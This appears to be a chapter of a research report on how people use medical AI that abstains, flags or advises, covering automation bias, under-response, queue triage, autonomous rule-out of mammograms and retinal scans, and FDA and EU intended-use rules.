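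## How do people decide when a system abstains, flags or advises?

Most estimates of how well people and AI systems work together assume that a person who receives a case from a system will decide it as they would have without the system. The tests of CoDoC relied on this assumption.

A change in the mix of cases may be enough to change how people judge them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists flagged 34% of these mammograms when they first read them in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Other radiologists later read the same set in a study and flagged 59%. They caught 84% of the cancers instead of 64%, but correctly cleared 67% of the women without cancer instead of 96%. Study conditions may explain part of the difference, but a deferral system also gives people an unusual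 mix of cases.

### Telling clinicians that the model abstained

People may also infer something from a system's abstention. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians. Each clinician judged nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, estimating how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each contributing. A patient could have all three conditions or none, and each has its own standard treatment.

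The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw the model's score for every condition. The other group saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions. The table covers only conditions that the model got wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses | Missed, per 100 conditions present | Wrongly diagnosed, per 100 conditions absent |
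|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 39 | 27 |
| The wrong prediction | 56% | 44 | 43 |
| A message that the model had deferred | 64% | 46 | 21 |

Withholding the wrong predictions restored most of the accuracy that clinicians had lost by seeing them. But clinicians who saw the message missed 18% more diagnoses than they did with no AI (46 instead of 39), although this difference could be due to chance. They also missed 35% more needed treatments, a statistically significant increase. A later version of the paper reports that this undertreatment was greatest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

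One possible explanation is that clinicians took the model's deferral as a negative result. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, pneumonia can seem to explain everything. The experiment was designed to prevent this by requiring clinicians to confirm, before continuing, that a deferring model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The visible scores may also have come to mind more easily, or the message may have made cases seem harder and changed how clinicians reasoned. Clinicians did rate these cases as slightly harder, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

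Treating an abstention as reassurance can be a mistake. The system in the earlier example answered "well" only if its estimated chance of illness was at most 0.5%. If its estimates are accurate, every patient it abstains on is more likely to be ill than any patient it clears.

The experiment has several limits. It was an online survey, so no patient depended on the answers. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so only about one in nine hidden predictions was right. A real system wouldn't have the correct diagnoses, so it would hide more correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

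### Announcing a deferral without the prediction

In another experiment, telling people that a model had deferred helped. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the model had deferred, chosen so that its best guess was right on exactly half.

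With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. Telling them only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and looked harder. Seeing the model's guess made them less accurate on average, whether or not they also knew about the deferral. A correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. People already tended to be right about the photographs that the model got right, so a correct guess had less room to help.

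The volunteers who originally labelled the whole collection were right about 96% of the time. The comparison is loose, because different people did the labelling and the researchers had picked unusually difficult photographs. Still, a designer who used the 96% figure to predict people's accuracy on deferred photographs would have greatly overestimated it.

A difference in what the two experiments hid may explain their results. Bondi and colleagues' model gave one answer per photograph, so hiding it left no other model output to look at. Jabbour and colleagues hid some scores and left others on the screen, where they could draw attention away from the missing ones. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data, uses and levels of expertise.

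Abstaining can also change how people treat the answers a system gives. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people AI advice on personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The other group believed that the AI advised selectively, though it abstained at random. All the advice was sound. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because constantly weighing advice against their own opinion was tiring. Those who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less. The same abstention rule could therefore help a hospital's specialists but lead its trainees to ignore good advice.

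A system can also delay its advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a method that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right about a case. If the person is more likely to be right, the system either withholds the AI's recommendation or shows it only after the person has made their own judgement.

### Choosing what to automate and what to show

Testing every possible design on people would take too long. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to use a single curve to predict how well a design will work. The paper's August 2026 version applies this method to fact-checking, where each statement is either true or false.

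Suppose an AI gives a probability x that a statement is true, and that its probabilities are accurate on average. V(x) is the chance that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. Simply following the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best achievable accuracy at x is therefore

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

If V(x) is the largest of the three, a person should decide. Otherwise, the system should decide alone.

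The shape of V also shows how much to tell the person. Where V bends upwards (is convex), people do better on average when they see the exact probability for each case than when they see one average for a group of cases. Where V is a straight line, the average works just as well. All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on how the designers chose which cases to send.

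In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. They could search the web, which the model could not, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they were right about different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

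The researchers used this curve to predict the accuracy of several policies, then tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without AI information | 74.8% | 74.7% |
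| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI information | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Automating the cases where the AI was confident and delegating the rest to people worked best, and it cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability on the delegated cases made no measurable difference, because a probability near 50% gives little information.

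The predictions were close, though people working without AI did better than predicted. This is probably because statements the AI is confident about are also a little easier for people, which the method does not account for.

When people decided every case, showing them a three-level signal worked about as well as showing the exact probability. The system sorted statements into three probability ranges and showed only the average for the statement's range, which was 24%, 57% or 81%. V was close to a straight line within each range, so people lost almost nothing by seeing the average instead of the exact figure.

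This is good evidence that limiting a system to a few outputs doesn't have to make decisions less accurate. But participants saw numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that "red", "amber" and "green" would work equally well. It also counted both kinds of error equally, so it doesn't cover decisions where the right threshold depends on the patient.

The participants' main mistake was trusting their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. This made their own judgements only slightly worse.

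Agarwal and colleagues then estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the AI alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best mixture of automation and delegation would reach 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points more, with people deciding 13.9% of the statements. If people decided every statement with the AI's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

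These are calculations from the 2024 curve, not a new experiment. They assume people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. But people might come to trust a visibly better model more. The participants were also members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might add more.

### Radiologists with AI advice

Professionals also failed to benefit from advice in a larger test. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The average opinion of five specialists served as the correct answer.

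The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't become more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information of their own but combined it poorly with the AI's.

The average combines two opposite effects. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. In the researchers' best-fitting model, two mistakes explain this. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own). They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, even though both came partly from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, a raised AI score may reflect the same shadow,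 which the radiologist then counts twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

Given these mistakes, the best design sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output. The AI was from 2019 and read only images, so the exact split would be different today.

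Showing people an uncertain prediction added almost nothing in the fact-checking experiment and did harm in the radiology and camera experiments. That is a good reason to hide the prediction when passing an uncertain case to a person. It is less clear whether to tell the person that the system deferred, since doing so helped people looking for animals but may have led clinicians to undertreat patients.

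### Cases that a tool leaves unflagged

A triage tool sends no message about most cases, so how people interpret the absence of a flag matters even more than with abstention. Direct evidence on this is scarce. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* found only two studies of AI used in practice to sort head scans before radiologists read them, and their main results were about how quickly radiologists reported flagged scans.

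The reader study *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* describes a physician who correctly identified a cancer, then changed the answer because the software had missed it. This shows that the mistake happens, but not how often. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested for this mistake by giving six radiologists fake AI results for 90 chest X-rays. Only four of the results were false negatives, too few for a precise estimate.

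In the mammography study with 758 examinations, radiologists flagged 46% of the examinations with AI support and 59% without it. With support, they raised 69 fewer false alarms but also found 23 fewer of the 379 cancers. The AI alone flagged 36%, so the radiologists' rate moved towards the AI's. This could have happened because the absence of AI marks reassured them, but the totals don't show which examinations they changed their minds about.

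A hospital can avoid part of the problem by hiding the flag from the radiologist, who then can't take a missing flag as a sign that the scan is normal. In one of the two head-scan studies, the software moved suspicious scans up the queue without the radiologists knowing, and the median time to report a flagged non-urgent scan still fell from 512 minutes to 19. Radiologists might eventually learn something from a scan's place in the queue, though.

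### Over-reliance, under-response and "advice only"

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Under-response is giving the output less weight than it deserves. The same people can do both. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy from 66% to 56%. Correct predictions raised it only from 80% to 85%, so clinicians still got 15% of those diagnoses wrong despite being shown the correct answer.

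Suppose a model with these effects makes 1,000 predictions and 100 of them are wrong.

| Who decides | Errors where the AI is right (900) | Errors where the AI is wrong (100) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 180 | 34 | 214 |
| Clinician with AI advice | 135 | 44 | 179 |
| AI alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Compared with the usual pathway, advice prevents 45 errors and causes 10 new ones through automation bias, where the clinician follows a wrong prediction. Compared with the AI alone, the clinician corrects 56 errors but makes 135 others by rejecting right predictions. This under-response therefore does more damage than automation bias. It would matter even more with a better model, which would give the clinician fewer wrong predictions to follow and more right ones to reject.

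The table counts all errors equally, which could be misleading. If many of the AI's 100 errors are dangerous, letting 44 of them through may be better than letting all 100 through, even if the total number of errors is higher. The figures also come from a small set of difficult cases, so the balance in a real hospital could be quite different.

Under-response looks common in records from practice, but these records are hard to interpret. Most AI alarms in screening are false, so a reader can reasonably dismiss one that later turns out to be right. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined a set-up in which an AI replaced the first reader. The second reader missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had correctly flagged. Readers who knew the flag came from an AI dismissed seven of the 13 and readers who didn't know dismissed six, so knowing seemed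 to make no difference. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a randomised trial, readers dismissed AI findings in some patients who later proved to have cancer. On review, however, the researchers knew of only a few definite errors by readers.

Calling a system "advice only" therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Automation bias leads people to turn some wrong advice into wrong decisions, so the label doesn't reduce the worst harm possible in a single case. People also under-respond to advice, which makes a model's accuracy a poor guide to the accuracy of the people it advises. In some real cases, advice effectively became the decision.

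One response is to clearly separate the work of AI from that of radiologists. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol called for this, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separation avoids both problems on the cases that the AI decides, but no human checks those cases for errors.

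If the system remains an adviser, its evaluators need to measure people's decisions separately when the advice is right, when it is wrong and when there is none. A model that is right 98% of the time gives only 20 wrong answers in an ordinary sample of 1,000 cases, so evaluators have to add known errors to the test, as Jabbour and Bernstein did.

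## What must be shown for a tool that sorts a queue, and for one that clears cases alone?

The same image-reading model can be used to sort a queue or to clear cases alone. If it wrongly calls a scan normal, the patient waits longer when the model only sorts the queue, but nobody reads the scan when the model clears cases alone. The makers of the two tools therefore have to prove different things.

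### Sorting a queue

Suppose 30 scans are waiting for one radiologist, who spends 10 minutes on each. The first scan waits 0 minutes and the last waits 290, so the average wait is 145 minutes. The table shows what happens when software moves some scans to the front.

| Scans moved to the front | Their average wait | Average wait for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 145 minutes |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 165 minutes |
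| 12 | 55 minutes | 205 minutes |

The radiologist works no faster, so the total waiting time is 4,350 minutes in every row, and sorting only redistributes it. With 4 flags, the radiologist reaches a flagged emergency 130 minutes sooner on average, but reaches an emergency that the software missed 20 minutes later. With 12 flags, the gain shrinks to 90 minutes and the loss grows to 60, so false alarms lengthen the wait for both groups.

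In general, if there are N scans of t minutes each and the software flags k of them, a flagged scan gains (N − k)t/2 minutes on average and an unflagged scan loses kt/2. If the software catches a share s of the emergencies, the average change for an emergency is

s(N − k)t/2 − (1 − s)kt/2 = (sN − k)t/2.

Emergencies are read sooner on average whenever the software's sensitivity, s, is higher than the share of scans it flags, k/N. Software that flags 4 scans in 30 only needs to exceed the 13% sensitivity it would achieve by picking scans at random. At 88% sensitivity, the average emergency is read 112 minutes sooner.

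This average is a poor guide to the delay for a patient whose emergency the software misses. In a fixed queue, 4 flagged scans can delay that patient by at most 40 minutes. In a real hospital, new scans keep arriving and any that are flagged can move ahead of the missed one, so the delay on a busy day could be much longer. The gain is also smaller if staff already put likely emergencies first. The maker has to measure the time saved for emergencies the software catches and the time lost for those it misses, compared with the order the hospital already uses.

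ContaCT, the first stroke-notification software in the US, alerts a specialist in parallel with the radiologist's normal work and leaves the radiologist's queue unchanged. When the FDA authorised it in 2018, it set conditions for later products of the same type, which are listed in the decision summary that Innolitics reproduces. A maker must test how accurate the software is on its own and report results separately for important groups of patients and types of scanner. The maker must also show "effective triage", for example a shorter time until a clinician reviews the urgent images, and warn users of situations in which the software may fail.

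In Viz.ai's comparison of times, the notification arrived before the radiologist's phone call for 42 of the 44 correctly flagged patients, by as much as 206 minutes. In the worst case it came almost 13 minutes after the call.

These figures cover only the patients who could benefit. The summary gives no waiting times for patients whose blockages ContaCT missed, about 18 of roughly 150, or for other patients whose images a busy specialist might read later. The FDA's argument that missed patients are no worse off is reasonable for a tool that only sends messages, but it would fail for one that reorders the reading list, because flagged patients would move ahead of the missed ones.

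The FDA also relied on published research to link faster notification to better health. One study estimated that each minute saved before stroke treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life. ContaCT notified specialists 51 minutes sooner on average, and if treatment also began 51 minutes sooner, patients would gain an average of about seven months. But Viz.ai measured when the specialist received the message, not when treatment began, and a patient may still have to wait for an ambulance or an operating room.

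### What a clearing tool has to prove

A tool that clears cases alone removes the human reader who might have caught its mistakes. Its maker has to show how many ill people it clears, and how many of them the usual reader would have found.

If the software only removes examinations from the queue, and radiologists read the rest as before, they can't recall more women than they would without it. Sensitivity then can't rise and specificity can't fall, so these two measures alone can't show whether the software improves screening. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) therefore compares predictive values and expected utility, which weighs missed cancers against avoided false alarms. The paper applied both to an American study that had reported better screening with a rule-out device, and found no significant improvement on either.

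The samples have to be large because cancer is rare in screening. As in the earlier calculation for certifying a threshold, a study needs to include 299 women with cancer, and the tool must clear none of them, to give 95% confidence that it would clear fewer than 1% of such women. At six cancers per 1,000 women, finding 299 takes about 50,000 examinations.

Follow-up has to be long because a woman whose mammogram nobody reads doesn't have a biopsy. If she has cancer, doctors may find it only as an interval cancer (one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next), which can take two years.

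Even then, an interval cancer isn't always someone's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%), even though they were reviewing known cases. A count of interval cancers after AI clearance is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison group whose mammograms radiologists read as usual.

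### Setting the threshold at each site

*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing thresholds called SA-ROC (Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic). Like conformal triage, it starts from a minimum predictive value for the low-risk group and one for the high-risk group, and leaves the cases in between to people. It tries every score in the hospital's own past cases as a threshold and keeps the widest low-risk and high-risk score ranges that meet those minimums.

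Kim and colleagues compared two FDA-cleared mammography products on 1,000 past examinations, about 400 of which showed cancer. The first product ranked cases better overall, with a 92.8% chance of scoring a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy case, compared with 88.2% for the second. But when the researchers allowed no cancers in the cleared group, the second product cleared 290 examinations and the first cleared 167.

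The order reversed because the strictest threshold depends entirely on the cancer with the lowest score, so one badly misjudged cancer can force a good product to clear very little. For the same reason, a threshold set to catch 100% of the cancers in a sample may still miss future ones. With 400 cancers in the sample, as many as 0.75% of future cancers could plausibly score below the threshold, even if nothing at the hospital changes. Kim and colleagues warn that very strict thresholds rest on few cases and may be unstable.

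Targets for negative predictive value are also easy to set too low when a disease is rare. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer, and the AI clears 60,000 of the women screened.

| Target for negative predictive value | Cancers allowed among the 60,000 | Share of all cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 60 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 6 | 1% |

Clearing 60,000 women at random would meet the 99% target, since only about 360 of them would have cancer. The same target was harder to meet in the data that Kim and colleagues used, where 40% of the examinations showed cancer. So a hospital can't copy a target from a place with a different prevalence. It would do better to decide how many cancers it is willing to clear and work out the target from that.

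Retrospective data from Norway show that a programme would miss more cancers as it cleared more examinations by AI alone. According to *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, clearing every examination with an AI score of 5 or less would have spared radiologists 55,150 of 99,489 examinations but missed 15 of the 688 cancers they had found. Raising the limit to 7 would have cleared another 15,297 examinations and missed 6 more cancers. That is about one cancer missed for every 3,700 examinations cleared at the first limit, and one for every 2,500 of the additional examinations cleared at the second.

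A software update can also change the effect of a threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one mammography product. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A site that installs an update and keeps its old threshold is in effect using a new rule, and it needs to check that rule on its own cases. A site that screens 24,000 women a year finds about 150 cancers, so collecting 299 for this check would take two years.

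### IDx-DR: clearing people who might never have had an eye examination

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnostic assessment without a clinician interpreting the images. It examines photographs of the retina taken in a primary care clinic and returns one of three outputs: more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. Patients with a positive result are referred to an eye specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* therefore describes the system as a screening tool for referral rather than for final diagnosis.

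*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider and more detailed images, which three experts graded without seeing the AI's answers. The company that made IDx-DR paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

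The trial's goals were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, and the results were 87.2% and 90.7%. The true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 82%, so the trial doesn't prove that the system would reach 85% elsewhere. Its statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, so a maker relying on that result would have greatly underestimated how many people the system misses in a clinic.

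The trial also had a procedure for unreadable images. If the software rejected the photographs, staff tried up to three times, then used eye drops to widen the pupils and tried up to three times more. Nearly a quarter of participants needed the drops. Of the 852 people with a completed expert grading, 33 still had no usable result, and 10 of those 33 had the disease.

The reported sensitivity leaves these ten people out. If a clinic refers everyone with unreadable images, 183 of the 208 ill people (88%) reach a specialist, compared with 173 (83%) if it sends them home. Another 40 participants had no completed expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

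IDx-DR misses about one in eight people with diabetic eye disease. A system with that miss rate would be a poor choice for clearing mammograms, but usual care for diabetic eye disease misses far more. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. Studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues found that eye doctors' own examinations caught between 33% and 73% of cases. If half of 100 people with the disease see a doctor who finds 73% of cases, about 37 get a diagnosis. IDx-DR would find about 87 if all 100 took the test. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so nearly everyone it missed had a milder form and could be found at the next annual test.

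This argument is weaker for patients who would have seen an eye doctor anyway. A doctor might notice diseases that IDx-DR does not look for. Of 11 participants with a possible sign of glaucoma, the system flagged only 5. A patient who skips an eye examination after a negative result may lose the chance of an early diagnosis.

The evidence is also specific to a particular camera. The developer later paired an improved version of the system with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new prospective study of that combination at eight primary care sites in 2023.

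### MASAI: one reader or two

Breast screening has a much stronger usual pathway, since two radiologists read every mammogram in many European programmes. In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read examinations that an AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

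Finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones were missed, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

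The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the AI passed narrowly. By a rough calculation, two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have made it fail. The best estimate is still that the AI group had fewer interval cancers, but a trial of more than 100,000 women was barely large enough to rule out a 20% rise.

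MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI support can replace two on most examinations. It doesn't show what happens when no radiologist reads them.

### PRAIM: a "normal" tag on examinations that radiologists still read

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of Vara's software at 12 German screening sites. The AI tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as "normal", and its "safety net" warned radiologists when they had judged an examination unsuspicious that the AI had rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose whether to use the AI.

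After statistical adjustment, the researchers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, with a similar recall rate. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment matters because some radiologists used Vara's viewer for examinations tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest. This made the two groups quite different, so the researchers had to change their original analysis plan.

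For clearing cases, the most useful figures concern the 262,055 examinations (56.7% of the total) that the AI tagged "normal". Radiologists found 45 cancers among them, or about one in 5,800. They also recalled 3,022 women from this group who turned out not to have cancer. If nobody had read these examinations, the programme would have avoided 67 false alarms and about 11,600 readings for each cancer it missed. Whether that is a good exchange depends on value judgements and on how much the delay would harm the women with cancer.

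Unaided radiologists might find more than the estimated 45 cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal", while those in the control group found 25 among 107,164, almost twice the rate. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 61 cancers across both groups. The difference in rates could be due to chance, the radiologists' choice of viewer, or a reassuring tag that made them look less carefully. They spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations with the tag and 67 seconds on the others.

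Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared every examination it tagged "normal". The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower. But clearing examinations can only lose cancers, so it can't explain the gain in detection. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses in the AI group, far more than the 20 that clearing would have lost. A programme could use the safety net and still have people read every examination.

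The calculation also leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The researchers planned to examine interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

### Vara's certificate to clear mammograms unread

On September 2, Vara (2026) announced a European certificate for clearing mammograms that no radiologist has read. It covers only organised population screening, not women who see a doctor about a lump. At least one radiologist must read every examination that isn't cleared this way. Programmes that now use two readers could therefore go from two to none for cleared examinations and from two to one for the rest, if their national guidelines allow it.

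Vara credits the certification largely to ATMON, the monitoring system that can return a site to full reading by radiologists. The system sets a threshold for each site and checks for changes in mammography equipment, technical faults and shifts in daily performance. Vara says it also tracks cancer detection and recall rates.

Some problems should show up quickly. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month, or about 100 each working day, and the AI normally clears 57 of those 100. If a new scanner raises that to 70 a day, the change should be obvious within a few days.

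A rise in missed cancers is much harder to notice, because nobody reads the examinations that contain them. At the rate in PRAIM, about once every five months such a site would clear a cancer that radiologists would have found. If the AI began to clear a tenth of all cancers, the number found each month would fall from about 12 to 11, and it would take more than two years to distinguish this drop clearly from chance. Combining data from many sites would shorten that time, but it could hide a fault at one of them. The records also arrive late. In PRAIM, the researchers waited at least 200 days after each screening for the final documentation of cancers.

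ATMON is therefore probably better at detecting changed equipment than at detecting missed cancers directly. Vara's announcements don't give the limits that trigger a return to full reading, or figures on how quickly ATMON has caught past problems. The company says it has monitored every case since 2019, but that experience comes from programmes where radiologists still read the mammograms and could reveal the AI's mistakes.

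Vara calls PRAIM "an important evidence base" for the new certificate, which covers AI that clears mammograms alone. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading instead, and that Vara has not named the body that assessed its product. Vara had already used PRAIM to support a different task. When its software was certified as an independent second reader in October 2025, Vara (2025) said the study had made the approval possible.

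The closest published test of clearing mammograms without a radiologist reading them used another company's product, Transpara. In the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, the AI classified low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so no woman depended on the AI alone. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract on cancer.fr. It also found 15% more cancers but recalled almost 15% more women, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

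As in PRAIM, the extra cancers must have been found in the examinations that people read with AI support, because clearing the other examinations could not add any. The trial's primary outcomes were workload, cancer detection and recalls. Standard reading found only about 200 cancers, so the trial was also too small to show that the AI clears fewer than 1% of cancers.

No published trial appears to have tested the exact use that Vara's certificate permits, in which its own software clears mammograms that no radiologist reads. The certificate makes such a trial easier to run, and Vara expects more prospective research before programmes adopt the product. Judging by MASAI, a randomised trial would need at least 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers.

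## How does a medical device's intended use set the evidence it needs?

Vara's mammogram-reading software is certified for organised breast screening but not for examining women who see a doctor about a lump, although it could read both groups' mammograms. This limit is part of the product's intended use (the "intended purpose" in EU law), which is the purpose, users, population and conditions for which its maker offers it. Regulators consider the intended use when deciding how much a maker has to prove before selling a product, and sometimes whether the maker has to prove anything.

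### How regulators establish intended use

In the US, a product's intended use is the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling, under the regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR). The FDA can infer this intent from the product's design, from the company's labels, advertisements and statements, and from the circumstances in which the company distributes the product. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, explains that promotional claims used to be central, but that since a change in 2021 the FDA can find an intended use without any.

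Suppose a maker labels its software as a triage tool for sorting the reading queue but adds a button that signs off every low-scoring scan as normal. The button is evidence that the maker intends the software to rule out disease. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation ties intended purpose more closely to what the maker writes in the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation.

Intended use also determines whether software is a medical device. US law defines a device largely by whether its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A program that analyses someone's retina for diabetic damage is a device, but one that analyses it to unlock a door is not, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on software that advises clinicians.

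### Class, comparison product and trial

The US sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices follow general rules, such as those on labelling and registration. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", requirements written for one type of product. Class III devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

Most makers of class II software use the 510(k) route, in which they show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ, as long as the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions and the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new product type through the De Novo route. The makers of ContaCT and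 IDx-DR did this, and later makers could then use those products as predicates.

A company with a new stroke-notification tool can therefore compare it with ContaCT. If the company wants the same model to clear scans on its own, ContaCT is no longer a valid predicate, because the intended use has changed.

The FDA put all four of the following types of image software in class II, but it wrote different special controls for them.

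| Product type | What it does | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Notifies a clinician of a possibly urgent case | The software is accurate, and clinicians review urgent cases sooner |
| Detection | Marks suspicious places on an image | Clinicians read images better with the marks than without |
| Diagnosis | Helps a clinician judge whether a finding is disease | Clinicians judge findings better with the software than without |
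| Autonomous | Gives a result that no clinician has interpreted | The result is accurate under real conditions, with the intended staff and cameras |

A product's class is a poor guide to the evidence behind it. The maker of detection or diagnosis software has to test doctors as well as the model, which makes sense because people often ignore good advice or follow bad advice. An autonomous product has no doctor to test, but the people who take the images can still spoil the result, so the IDx-DR trial had ordinary clinic staff take them.

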